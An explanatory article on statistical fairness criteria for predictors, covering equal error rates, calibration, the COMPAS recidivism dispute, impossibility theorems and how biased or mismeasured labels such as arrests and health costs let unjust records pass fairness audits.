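# Equal error rates and historically entrenched inequality

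## Error rates, base rates and the dispute over COMPAS risk scores

Banks, employers, universities and courts use statistical predictors to help them make decisions about people. A predictor uses what an institution knows about someone, such as income or past convictions, to estimate something the institution does not know, such as whether that person will repay a loan. Developers build it by fitting it to past records in which the outcome is known. Researchers in computer science, law and philosophy study whether such predictors are fair to different social groups. One popular standard of fairness requires a predictor to err equally often for each group. Critics call this standard conservative in the non-partisan sense that it preserves the existing distribution of advantage, whatever produced it.

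### Two groups of applicants

Suppose an employer has records on 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. The records label 500 people in A as qualified, and 300 in B. A label is the recorded outcome that developers train a predictor to reproduce and later score it against. It need not be the truth about anybody; it is only what is on file. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive, so 50% for A and 30% for B. The employer runs a predictor over all 2,000 people and accepts everyone it marks positive, with these results:

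| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and accepted | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 100 | 140 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 80% | 63% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the predictor marks positive. The TPR is the same share among people with a positive label, 400 of 500 in A and 240 of 300 in B. The FPR is the share among people with a negative label, 100 of 500 in A and 140 of 700 in B. The PPV is the share of people the employer accepted who were qualified, 400 of 500 in A and 240 of 380 in B.

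In symbols, let Y be the label and Ŷ the prediction, each 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and read P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) as the share with a positive prediction among those with a positive label. Then:

- base rate: p = P(Y = 1)
- selection rate: P(Ŷ = 1)
- TPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1)
- FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)
- PPV = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1)

Each of the main fairness criteria sets one or two such quantities equal across groups.

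- Equalised odds: TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B).
- Equal true positive rates: TPR(A) = TPR(B), with no condition on false positives. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named this criterion "equal opportunity"; the plainer name avoids confusion with the political ideal.
- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B), whatever the labels are.
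- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) for every score s. This one is for predictors that return a score S instead of a yes or no. In its stricter form, a score of 0.7 also has to mean that 70% of the people who get it have positive labels, in each group.

Error-rate parity refers to criteria that equalise TPR, FPR or both. The employer's predictor satisfies equalised odds exactly but misses demographic parity by 12 percentage points. It also fails predictive parity, PPV(A) = PPV(B), which is the closest equivalent to calibration for a yes-or-no prediction. The two are easy to confuse, but Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still give unequal PPVs once a threshold is applied, because the two groups' scores may be distributed differently above it.

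### COMPAS in Broward County

Much of the argument over these criteria goes back to one commercial product. COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sold to American courts, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Race is not among its inputs. Broward County, Florida, used the score mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records and looked for new arrests within two years. The reporters counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". A positive prediction is bad news in this setting, and a false positive is someone whom COMPAS rated higher risk and whom the police did not arrest again. These are the counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, with the rates that follow from them:

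| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| TPR | 72% | 52% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, 48% of white defendants had low scores, compared with 28% of black defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased.

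Northpointe replied that a rating meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race, since about 60% of those rated higher risk were arrested again in both groups. It called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores. As Chouldechova explains, Northpointe demonstrated predictive parity, and the outside researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp demonstrated calibration. Retellings usually describe Northpointe's own defence as one based on calibration. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) still takes the approximate calibration of COMPAS as a starting point. ProPublica accepted the 60% figure but stood by its conclusion. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

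Both parties' figures were correct, as Castro, in *Just Machines*, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) agree, but they divided the same false positives by different totals. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains that calibration concerns false positives as a share of predictions, while the false positive rate gives them as a share of a true outcome. The 805 black and 349 white false positives were 37% and 41% of the defendants in each group rated higher risk, which makes white defendants look slightly worse off. They were 45% and 23% of the defendants in each group who had no new arrest.

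*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a processing error that had inflated the data set's overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the positive predictive value (PPV) but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, and it does not settle the dispute in either side's favor. The gap in error rates does not depend on ProPublica's choice of cutoff either. Some critics thought the cutoff was too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance persisted at the higher one they preferred.

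### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The clash is a matter of arithmetic. In a group of N people with base rate p, a predictor produces TPR × p × N true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, because PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and solving for FPR gives the identity that Chouldechova put at the centre of the dispute:

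FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only the first factor in the identity differs between them, so their FPRs must differ. Suppose the employer requires a PPV of 80% and a TPR of 80% in both groups. The FPR is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in A and 3/7 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6% in B, where 60 of the 700 unqualified applicants are accepted. The employer could raise B's FPR to 20% by accepting another 80 unqualified people, but B's PPV would then fall to the 63% in the first table. When base rates differ, no setting of the predictor can equalize PPV, TPR and FPR while still making both true and false positives.

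The same rule holds for the Broward figures. The first factor is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If the PPV and TPR for black defendants had been the same as for white defendants, their FPR would still have been 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. So the difference in base rates accounts for a good part of the gap. The rest comes from the higher TPR among black defendants, partly offset by their slightly higher PPV.

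Lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level, while also keeping PPV at the white level, would by Chouldechova's calculation raise the false negative rate for black defendants to around 70%. The tool would then miss most black defendants who reoffend. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity and let the cutoff differ by group. Long objects that, at some scores, a court would then detain white defendants and release black defendants with the same estimated risk. He also denies that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves, which is a moral claim that arithmetic cannot settle.

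Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. Their conditions are strict calibration and equal average scores across groups, both among people with positive labels and among people with negative labels. Strict calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If u is the average score among the group's positives and v is the average among its negatives, then p = p × u + (1 − p) × v, which rearranges to v = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − u). This gives v = 1 − u for group A (p = 0.5) and v = 3/7 × (1 − u) for group B (p = 0.3). Since u and v must be the same in both groups, both equations hold only when u = 1 and v = 0, which requires a predictor that gives every positive a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0.

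Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can meet all three conditions only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. A score that nearly meets all three must have nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem holds for any way of assigning scores, including a panel of human judges. Chouldechova's identity allows the same exception for perfect prediction, since a perfect predictor has a PPV of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group, whatever the base rates.

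Real predictors are imperfect, and ordinary training favours calibration over equal error rates. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Classification* explains that standard machine learning tends to produce approximate calibration by group even when no one aims for it, provided that the features reveal group membership. The best possible score generally violates equalised odds. The calibration a vendor cites is therefore often a by-product of standard training, while equal error rates usually require deliberate intervention.

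### Where equalised odds came from

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces these criteria to the American debate over educational and employment tests that followed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that two definitions of a fair test conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group membership. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalised odds in 1976, but did not recommend it. Work on such criteria then largely stopped until computer scientists took them up afresh about four decades later.

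Hardt and colleagues wanted a test that anyone could run with only the predictions, the labels and the group memberships. They saw little use in hiding race or sex from a predictor, because other features encode both. They objected that a firm can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. They also objected that demographic parity rules out a perfectly accurate predictor wherever base rates differ, even though such a predictor, in their view, "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome".

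Equalised odds always permits a predictor that matches the labels perfectly, and "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" presents this as one of the criterion's chief merits. A developer can get closer to fairness by predicting the labels more accurately, so fairness and accuracy no longer conflict. The paper also values the incentive to collect better data. Equalised odds limits accuracy for every group to what the predictor can achieve for the group it handles worst, so a lender with poor information about a minority loses profit until it gathers better data. The paper's method needs no retraining. It applies a separate cutoff for each group to an existing score, with some randomisation where cutoffs alone cannot equalise both error rates.

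"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compared lending rules using American credit scores from 2003, covering about 300,000 people. A lender using one cutoff for everybody kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Requiring equal true positive rates reduced this to 92.8%, equalised odds to 80.2% and demographic parity to 69.8%. These figures depend on an assumed ratio between the cost of a default and the gain from a good loan, and on a broad definition of default, so the ranking of the rules is more informative than the exact percentages.

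Hardt and colleagues warned that the recorded outcome may itself be unreliable or biased, and that satisfying equalised odds does not prove fairness. Critics nonetheless object to the criterion's central merit, which is that a perfectly accurate predictor satisfies it. A predictor that accepts exactly the 500 people in A and the 300 in B whom the records label qualified makes no errors, so it passes every test of error-rate parity, even if past injustice is the whole reason the figures are 500 and 300. Critics therefore call the criterion conservative, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, class such criteria as "bias preserving" for the same reason.

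## What equal error rates imply for who is selected

Wachter and colleagues classify fairness metrics by whether a perfect predictor, one that reproduces every label, always satisfies them. To test a metric, they write it as a formula, replace the prediction Ŷ with the label Y, and check whether the formula holds for every possible set of records. They call the metric bias preserving if the formula always holds and bias transforming if it can fail.

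A predictor that copies the labels perfectly selects everyone with a positive label, so its true positive rate is 100% in every group. It satisfies demographic parity only if the groups' base rates are equal. In the employer's records, the base rates are 50% for group A and 30% for group B, so this predictor would miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

### Which metrics a perfect predictor satisfies

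Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 survey by Verma and Rubin and counted 13 as bias preserving. A perfect predictor always satisfies 11 of the 13. These include equalised odds and its two halves, predictive parity, calibration, equal overall accuracy and the equal average scores in the theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. The other two forbid a predictor from using race or sex directly, so a perfect predictor satisfies them only if it doesn't need that information. The seven bias-transforming metrics are demographic parity, a version of it that compares people who are alike in a chosen respect such as salary, a rule that similar individuals get similar treatment, and four metrics based on causal models.

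The charge of conservatism therefore also applies to metrics other than equal error rates. Northpointe defended COMPAS with predictive parity and ProPublica attacked it over unequal error rates, yet a perfect predictor of rearrest would have satisfied both. Wachter and colleagues regard the choice among bias-preserving metrics as an engineering decision about how to distribute errors, since all of them take the labels as the target. They also point out that equalised odds is demographic parity applied separately to people with positive labels and people with negative labels. Anyone who adopts it has decided, usually without argument, that the label justifies treating people differently.

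The name "bias preserving" can mislead, because it means only that a perfect copy of the records satisfies the metric. Other predictors can satisfy it too. An employer who accepts everybody satisfies equalised odds, as does one who draws lots, and both select the same share of each group. Wachter and colleagues reply in an appendix that developers want the most accurate predictor, and that a perfect copy of the labels is the ideal they are working towards.

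The classification is also purely formal without a moral premise. Wachter and colleagues define bias neutrally, as any systematic preference for making positive decisions about one group, so preserving a bias is objectionable only if the inequality in the records is objectionable. They assume that at least some of it is, and they concede that a reader who rejects this assumption can also reject the conclusion.

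### The selection gap under equalised odds

No real predictor of hiring, repayment or crime is perfect, so the test leaves open how closely an imperfect predictor follows the records. A short derivation settles this for equalised odds. The people whom a predictor marks positive are either true positives or false positives. In a group with base rate p, true positives make up p × TPR of the group and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR, so

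selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Equalised odds gives both groups the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting B's selection rate from A's then leaves

selection gap = (TPR − FPR) × (base rate of A − base rate of B)

The employer's original predictor had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups. The formula gives a gap of 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, which is the difference between the two groups' selection rates of 50% and 38%.

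The multiplier, TPR − FPR, measures how well the predictor separates people with positive labels from people with negative ones. It is 0 for a lottery, 1 for a perfect predictor, and negative only for a predictor that does worse than a lottery. Under equalised odds, any useful predictor therefore selects a larger share of the group with the higher base rate. The gap in selection rates never exceeds the gap in base rates in the records, and approaches it as prediction improves.

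Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive the same product and illustrate it with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of its established applicants repay on time, compared with a tenth of its young applicants. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups, the bank preselects 43% of established applicants and 34% of young ones. It can equalise both selection rates and error rates only by setting the TPR equal to the FPR, say at 30% each, which would give applicants who would repay no better chance of preselection than those who would not.

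Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) proved in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that a predictor satisfying equalised odds has a selection gap no larger than the perfect predictor's. They present this as reassurance, because a developer can impose equalised odds without making the disparity in the records worse. Critics of the criterion can accept the theorem and still object that the disparity in the records is the wrong upper limit.

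Equalised odds can permit a large gap in selection rates. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) notes that when base rates differ greatly, the criterion allows predictions to depend strongly on group membership. With base rates of 90% and 10%, for example, a predictor with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% in both groups would satisfy equalised odds while selecting 86% of one group and 14% of the other.

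### How imposing parity changes decisions

Imposing equalised odds can change who is selected. The derivation started from a predictor that already satisfied the criterion, and most predictors do not. For example, suppose the employer buys a score with only two values, 0.8 and 0.2. The score is calibrated, so in both groups 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers are qualified. Half of A scores high, but only one sixth of B does. The base rates are the same as before, since 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.5 and 1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.2 = 0.3.

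Suppose also that the employer considers missing a qualified applicant twice as bad as accepting an unqualified one. It is then worth accepting a high scorer but not a low scorer, so without a fairness constraint the employer accepts all the high scorers and no one else. High scorers make up 50% of A and 16.7% of B, so the selection gap is 33 points, compared with 20 in the records. The error rates also differ widely, with a TPR of 80% in A and 44% in B, and an FPR of 20% in A and 5% in B.

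To equalise error rates, the employer needs to know which combinations of them the score can deliver. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows these combinations by plotting TPR against FPR as the cutoff falls from a level nobody reaches to one everybody reaches. With only two scores, each group's curve is two straight lines that meet at the point where the employer accepts all the high scorers and nobody else. Points along the lines correspond to lotteries, such as accepting a random half of the high scorers.

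Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same FPR and TPR. The lower part of A's curve is the line TPR = 4 × FPR, and the upper part of B's curve is the line TPR = 5/12 + 7/12 × FPR. These lines cross at an FPR of 5/41 (about 12%) and a TPR of 20/41 (about 49%), which is the only point the curves share between their ends. It is also the point where this employer loses least by satisfying equalised odds. To reach it, the employer accepts a random 61% of A's high scorers, all of B's high scorers and a random 8% of B's low scorers.

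| Rule | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high scorers | 50% | 16.7% | 33 points |
| Equalised odds | 30.5% | 23.2% | 7 points |
| Equal TPRs, at 80% | 50% | 70% | −20 points |
| Perfect predictor | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

Equalised odds cuts the gap from 33 points to 7, a large change in who gets a job. But three quarters of the narrowing comes from A's losses. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, about 195 high scorers from A lose a place and 65 low scorers from B gain one. Philosophers know this kind of result from the levelling-down objection to equality, which is that one can make people equal by making the better-off worse off, even if this helps others less or not at all.

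Better prediction would then undo much of the narrowing. If the employer moved from the two-valued score to a perfect predictor, acceptances would rise from 23% to 30% in B and from 30% to 50% in A, so the gap would nearly triple, from 7 to 20 percentage points. As Hardt and colleagues observed, equalised odds gives the employer an incentive to collect better data. Better data would benefit qualified people in both groups, but it would also widen the selection gap back towards the gap in the records.

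Requiring equal true positive rates (TPRs) but not equal false positive rates gives quite a different result. The employer can select all of A's high scorers, for a TPR of 80%, but must then select 80% of the qualified people in B. This requires 700 places for B. Only 167 people in B score high, so the remaining places go to a random 64% of B's low scorers. B's selection rate rises to 70%, well above A's, even though its base rate is lower. At the assumed costs, this is the cheapest way to equalise the TPRs, and it costs the employer less than equalised odds.

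The limit on the selection gap doesn't hold here because its derivation requires equal FPRs, and B's FPR is now 66% while A's is still 20%. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) includes a related warning that equal TPRs and predictive parity can hold together under unequal base rates only if the FPRs differ, and that they may have to differ a lot.

The result also depends on how the employer weighs the two kinds of mistake. An employer who considered them equally bad would equalise the TPRs at 44% by turning away many of A's high scorers, and would accept 28% of A and 17% of B. Equal TPRs can therefore leave either group with the higher selection rate.

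Whether B benefits from a 70% selection rate depends on how acceptance affects the people accepted. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* that enforcing a metric by adjusting predictions often fails to produce the fair distribution that motivated the metric, and can harm the people it was meant to protect. In their lending example, a loan helps a borrower who can repay it and hurts one who defaults. If the two-valued score were a credit score, equalizing TPRs at 80% would give loans to 107 more people in B who would repay and 427 more who would default.

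### The adjustment procedure and the credit-score study

The two-score calculation is a small case of a general procedure from Hardt and colleagues. It works as follows.

1. The developer draws an ROC curve for each group. The area between the curve and the diagonal contains every pair of error rates that cutoffs and lotteries can achieve for that group.
2. The developer finds the overlap of these areas. Its upper edge follows whichever group's curve is lowest at each FPR.
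3. The developer picks the point on that edge with the lowest expected cost.
4. For each group, the developer converts the point back into a rule. One cutoff is enough if the point lies on the group's own curve. Otherwise the rule has two cutoffs: it accepts everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and uses a weighted coin in between.

Equal true positive rates (TPRs) are easier to arrange. The developer chooses a common TPR and sets the cutoff in each group that produces it. If the score is finely graded, the developer doesn't need to randomize any decisions.

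Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is the best possible estimate from the available data, retraining on the same data cannot produce a predictor that satisfies equalised odds with a lower expected loss than this adjustment achieves. They still recommend seeking better features and more data first, and using the adjustment only when that is no longer an option.

Their study of American credit scores applied the procedure to TransRisk scores from the credit bureau TransUnion. It counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. A score of 620, the common cutoff for prime loans, corresponded to a default rate of 18% by this measure, though only about 2% on an individual new loan. The study assumed a lender that broke even at 18%, so lending to a defaulter cost it about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who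 would have paid.

With one cutoff for everyone, black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Under demographic parity, the imbalance was reversed. Within each racial group, the cutoff for equal true positive rates and the average cutoff for equalised odds both fell between the profit-maximising cutoff and the one for demographic parity. On real data, equalising error rates moved loans towards the groups with lower scores but did not equalise selection rates.

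The scores also predicted default less accurately for minority applicants than for white ones. A lender required to equalise only TPRs can still use its better information about white applicants, but equalised odds prevents this. That explains much of the difference in lost profit, which was about 20% of the maximum under equalised odds and about 7% under equal TPRs. Equalised odds also made the lender more cautious, so creditworthy people in all groups found it slightly harder to get a loan.

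### Disparity amplification

The unconstrained employer turned a 20-point gap in the records into a 33-point gap in acceptances. Yeom and Tschantz (2018) call this disparity amplification in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*. A predictor exhibits it if the selection gap is larger than the gap in the trait that the decision is really about. Here that trait is being qualified, not being labeled as qualified. Institutions can seldom observe the trait directly, so the definition is mainly useful for comparing fairness metrics under different assumptions about the labels.

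If the labels are correct, equalised odds rules out disparity amplification, since its selection gap cannot exceed the base-rate gap. Predictive parity does the opposite. Let PPV be the share of accepted people who are qualified, as before, and let M be the share of rejected people who are qualified. A group with selection rate q has a base rate of q × PPV + (1 − q) × M. If PPV and M are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's and rearranging gives

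selection gap = base-rate gap ÷ (PPV − M)

Under equalised odds, the gap in selection rates equals the base-rate gap multiplied by a number no greater than 1. Predictive parity instead divides the base-rate gap by a number no greater than 1, so the selection gap is at least as large as the base-rate gap. The employer who took all the high scorers had a PPV of 80% and an M of 20% in both groups, a difference of 0.6, so the 20-point base-rate gap became a selection gap of 20 ÷ 0.6, or about 33 points. Yeom and Tschantz proved that a predictor can satisfy predictive parity while accepting nearly everyone in one group and nearly no one in the other.

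Calibration is somewhat stricter. If the labels are correct, the gap between the groups' average scores must equal the base-rate gap, as in the two-score example, where the averages are 0.5 and 0.3. But institutions make decisions using cutoffs, and a cutoff can amplify the gap. Yeom and Tschantz give an extreme example in which half of each group has a positive label. Everyone in the first group scores 0.5, and almost everyone in the second scores slightly more. The scores are calibrated, yet a cutoff between the two values accepts almost all of the second group and none of the first.

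The COMPAS counts show a milder version of this effect. The tool rated 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants higher risk, a gap of 24 points, twice the 12-point gap in rearrests. If its TPR and FPR for black defendants had matched those for white defendants, the gap in ratings would have been about 3.5 points. Predictive parity and calibration allow a predictor to exceed the disparity in the records by more than equalised odds does, so by this criterion they are open to a stronger objection.

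That ranking assumes correct labels. Yeom and Tschantz also proved that a predictor can satisfy equalised odds and still amplify disparity when the labels are biased. Suppose that 40% of B is qualified but only 30% is recorded as qualified, because managers underrated some of them. The true gap is then 10 points. The employer's original predictor satisfied equalised odds on the recorded labels and had a selection gap of 12 points, so it slightly amplified the true disparity. A perfect predictor of those labels would double it.

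For such cases, Yeom and Tschantz propose a test with an adjustable limit. The user estimates what fraction of the gap in the labels reflects a real difference, and the selection gap may not exceed that fraction of the label gap. A fraction of 0 gives demographic parity, and a fraction of 1 gives the limit that equalised odds implies. If the user estimates that half of the 20-point gap is real, the limit is 10 points. The test therefore depends on an estimate that the records cannot supply. An estimate that is too high allows amplification, and one that is too low limits how accurate the predictor can be.

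Disparity amplification addresses only mismeasured labels. If past injustice really did leave fewer people in group B qualified, the labels are correct and a perfect predictor does not amplify the disparity. Yeom and Tschantz do not treat the absence of amplification as sufficient for fairness. They do not treat it as always necessary either, since widening a disparity in favour of an oppressed group may be fair when the aim is to correct historical wrongs.

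### What a predictor's passing the test establishes

Neither the TPR nor the FPR depends on how many people have each label. Suppose 300 people in B are qualified, but 500 would have been without past discrimination in schooling. A predictor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups satisfies equalised odds on the actual records. One with the same rates would also satisfy it on the records of the fairer history, where it would select 50% of each group. An auditor who sees only the error rates therefore cannot tell the two histories apart.

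Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios to show that more data of the same kind would not help. In one, the best available score combines relevant conduct, such as a driving record, with group membership, which looks like profiling. In the other, the best score is a person's wealth, which determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ between groups. Groups, labels and scores have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so any test that uses only these quantities must give the same result for both, although most people would judge the two scenarios differently.

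In both scenarios, the best score violates equalised odds and the same calculation corrects it. In the profiling case, the correction removes the use of group membership, while in the wealth case it introduces group membership to adjust the wealth score in favour of the poorer group. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination" and compare it to affirmative action. They argue that uncertainty makes the score more closely tied to group membership than the labels are, and that the decision maker should bear the burden of that uncertainty. The correction addresses the disparity that imperfect prediction adds, but not the disparity already in the labels.

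The central argument therefore shows that equalised odds is compatible with an unjust record, because a predictor can satisfy it while reproducing the record completely. The criterion does not cause the injustice, which was in the labels before anyone trained a predictor on them. Adopting it also does not always favour the group with more positive labels, because the effect depends on what the institution was doing before. The employer with the two-valued score would narrow the gap by 26 points. Bargh and colleagues describe a bank that preselects 30% of each group, with unequal FPRs, and would open a gap of 9 points by equalising the FPRs at 30%.

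Wachter and colleagues go further, warning that bias-preserving metrics risk "freezing" social injustices in place. For equalised odds, the formula shows how much this warning depends on the predictor's accuracy. A weak predictor that satisfies the criterion selects the groups at similar rates, however unequal the records are, while an accurate one nearly reproduces the inequality in the records. The warning also depends on the institution stopping its inquiry once it passes the test and leaving the labels unexamined.

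## How past injustice gets into the labels

The employer's records label 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group A as qualified, and 300 of the 1,000 in group B. Two quite different histories could have produced those numbers.

History 1 has 500 qualified people in B, the same number as in A, but prejudiced managers recorded 200 of them as unqualified. In history 2, the managers made no mistakes, but only 300 people in B are qualified because B's members went to worse schools. With equal schools, 500 would have been qualified.

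Suppose that everything else on file is also the same in both histories. The employer then ends up with the same predictor either way. If it predicts the labels perfectly, the results are:

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in B labelled qualified | 300 | 300 |
| People in B actually qualified | 500 | 300 |
| TPR and FPR against the labels, in both groups | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% |
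| Share of A's qualified people selected | 100% | 100% |
| Share of B's qualified people selected | 60% | 100% |

The predictor passes every test of error-rate parity in both histories. Yet in history 1 it turns away 200 qualified people from B and none from A. An audit cannot detect this, because it counts an error only where the prediction and the label disagree, and here they always agree. In history 2 the predictor does make no mistakes, as the audit reports. If that result is unjust, it is because bad schools left fewer people in B able to do the job.

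In history 1, the label is mismeasured, meaning that it misstates the fact it stands for more often for one group. In history 2, the label correctly records an unjustly caused outcome, a difference that injustice produced. Critics of equal error rates use examples of both, often without distinguishing them. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that equalised odds and calibration do not explicitly forbid a predictor from preserving an existing bias. Their example is police who unfairly decide more often that members of minorities have broken parole, which is mismeasurement. Applying the objection to poverty or schooling would require a different argument and different evidence.

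### Labels that misstate the facts

Criminal records are the standard example of mismeasurement. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the legal scholar Mayson (2019) points out that most tools American courts use to predict crime actually predict arrest, because nobody has a list of who committed past crimes. Victims never report most crimes, and the police solve only some of those they hear about. In 2017, the police forces that sent figures to the FBI cleared 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences by arrest.

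These gaps matter more for fairness because they differ by race. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but the police have arrested black users far more often. Federal investigators in New Orleans, Ferguson and Baltimore also found racial disparities in arrests that crime rates alone could not explain.

Suppose 1,000 people are released in each of two neighbourhoods, and 400 in each go on to commit an offence. The police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, so they arrest 200 people in the first and 100 in the second. A predictor that forecasts arrests perfectly has error rates of zero in both neighbourhoods when measured against arrests, but it labels twice as many people high risk in the first, even though the same number offend in each.

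Calibration does not help either. Someone with a 20% chance of arrest has a 40% chance of offending in the first neighbourhood and an 80% chance in the second. A score calibrated to arrest in both places therefore corresponds to very different chances of offending, and it overstates the relative danger from people who live where the police are more active.

A similar problem arises when employers try to predict merit. If the label is "our managers hired this person", a perfect predictor copies the managers' choices, including the prejudiced ones. Varley and Belle (2019) argue in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* that when biased people assigned the labels, requiring equal true positive rates ensures that the bias continues.

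Using later performance as the label only partly avoids the problem. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical company that predicts performance reviews from applicants' CVs and checks its model for fairness against those same reviews. Research has found that performance reviews are often discriminatory. They can be too low on average for some groups and also a less reliable measure of those groups' work.

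Other labels are missing. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it made the loan, so it can measure error rates only for people its loan officers approved in the past, who may differ a lot from the people now applying. The missing labels can make a group look better or worse than it is. If loan officers approved only the safest applicants from B, B's borrowers would look unusually reliable in the bank's records. Police who stop one racial group more often will find more of that group's drugs, and Loftus and colleagues warn that the resulting data can seem to justify the stops.

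Even a complete record of applicants can leave out people who were discouraged from applying. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a firm that women know not to apply to. Its treatment of the few women who do apply may look fair because its reputation has already turned the others away.

### Health costs as a measure of illness

The best-known case of a mismeasured label comes from medicine. American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had the scores and medical records of about 6,000 black and 43,500 white patients at a large hospital, so they could check how ill patients with the same score were.

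At any given score, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. This happened because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's costs, using cost as the label on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both races. But the health system spends less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because black patients have less access to care. A black patient with the same expected costs as a white patient therefore tended to be sicker.

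Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the black share of patients the algorithm selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained new predictors on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and about 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the developer to test a label that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among black patients at a given score by 84%.

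None of this required a separate cutoff for each race or a new fairness metric. The cost figures were accurate but were a misleading measure of need, so checking the billing data for errors would have found nothing. A perfect predictor of high costs would have had equal error rates for both races and still passed over sick black patients whose care had been cheap.

### Which metrics survive biased labels

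Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the label with better evidence, but most institutions have only the label they distrust. They can still use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how far off a fairness result could be if some of the labels were wrong.

In history 1, the employer's original predictor has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% on the labels in both groups. In B, it accepts 240 of the 300 people labelled qualified and 140 of the 700 labelled unqualified. Of those 700, 200 are actually qualified. If none of the 140 acceptances went to them, B's true TPR is 240/500, or 48%, and its true FPR is 140/500, or 28%. If all 140 did, the TPR is 380/500, or 76%, and the FPR is 0%. A's rates are 80% and 20%, so the predictor satisfies equalised odds on the labels but not on actual qualifications. The larger of the two gaps between the groups is 32 percentage points in the first case and 20 in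 the second. The smallest it can be is 12 points, which happens if 100 of the 140 acceptances went to qualified people.

Fawkes and colleagues automated this kind of reasoning. The analyst states what share of the labels might be wrong, or what share of the population might be missing, and adds any assumptions about how the errors arose. A solver then searches for the smallest and largest values the fairness metric could truly have, given those inputs and the recorded data.

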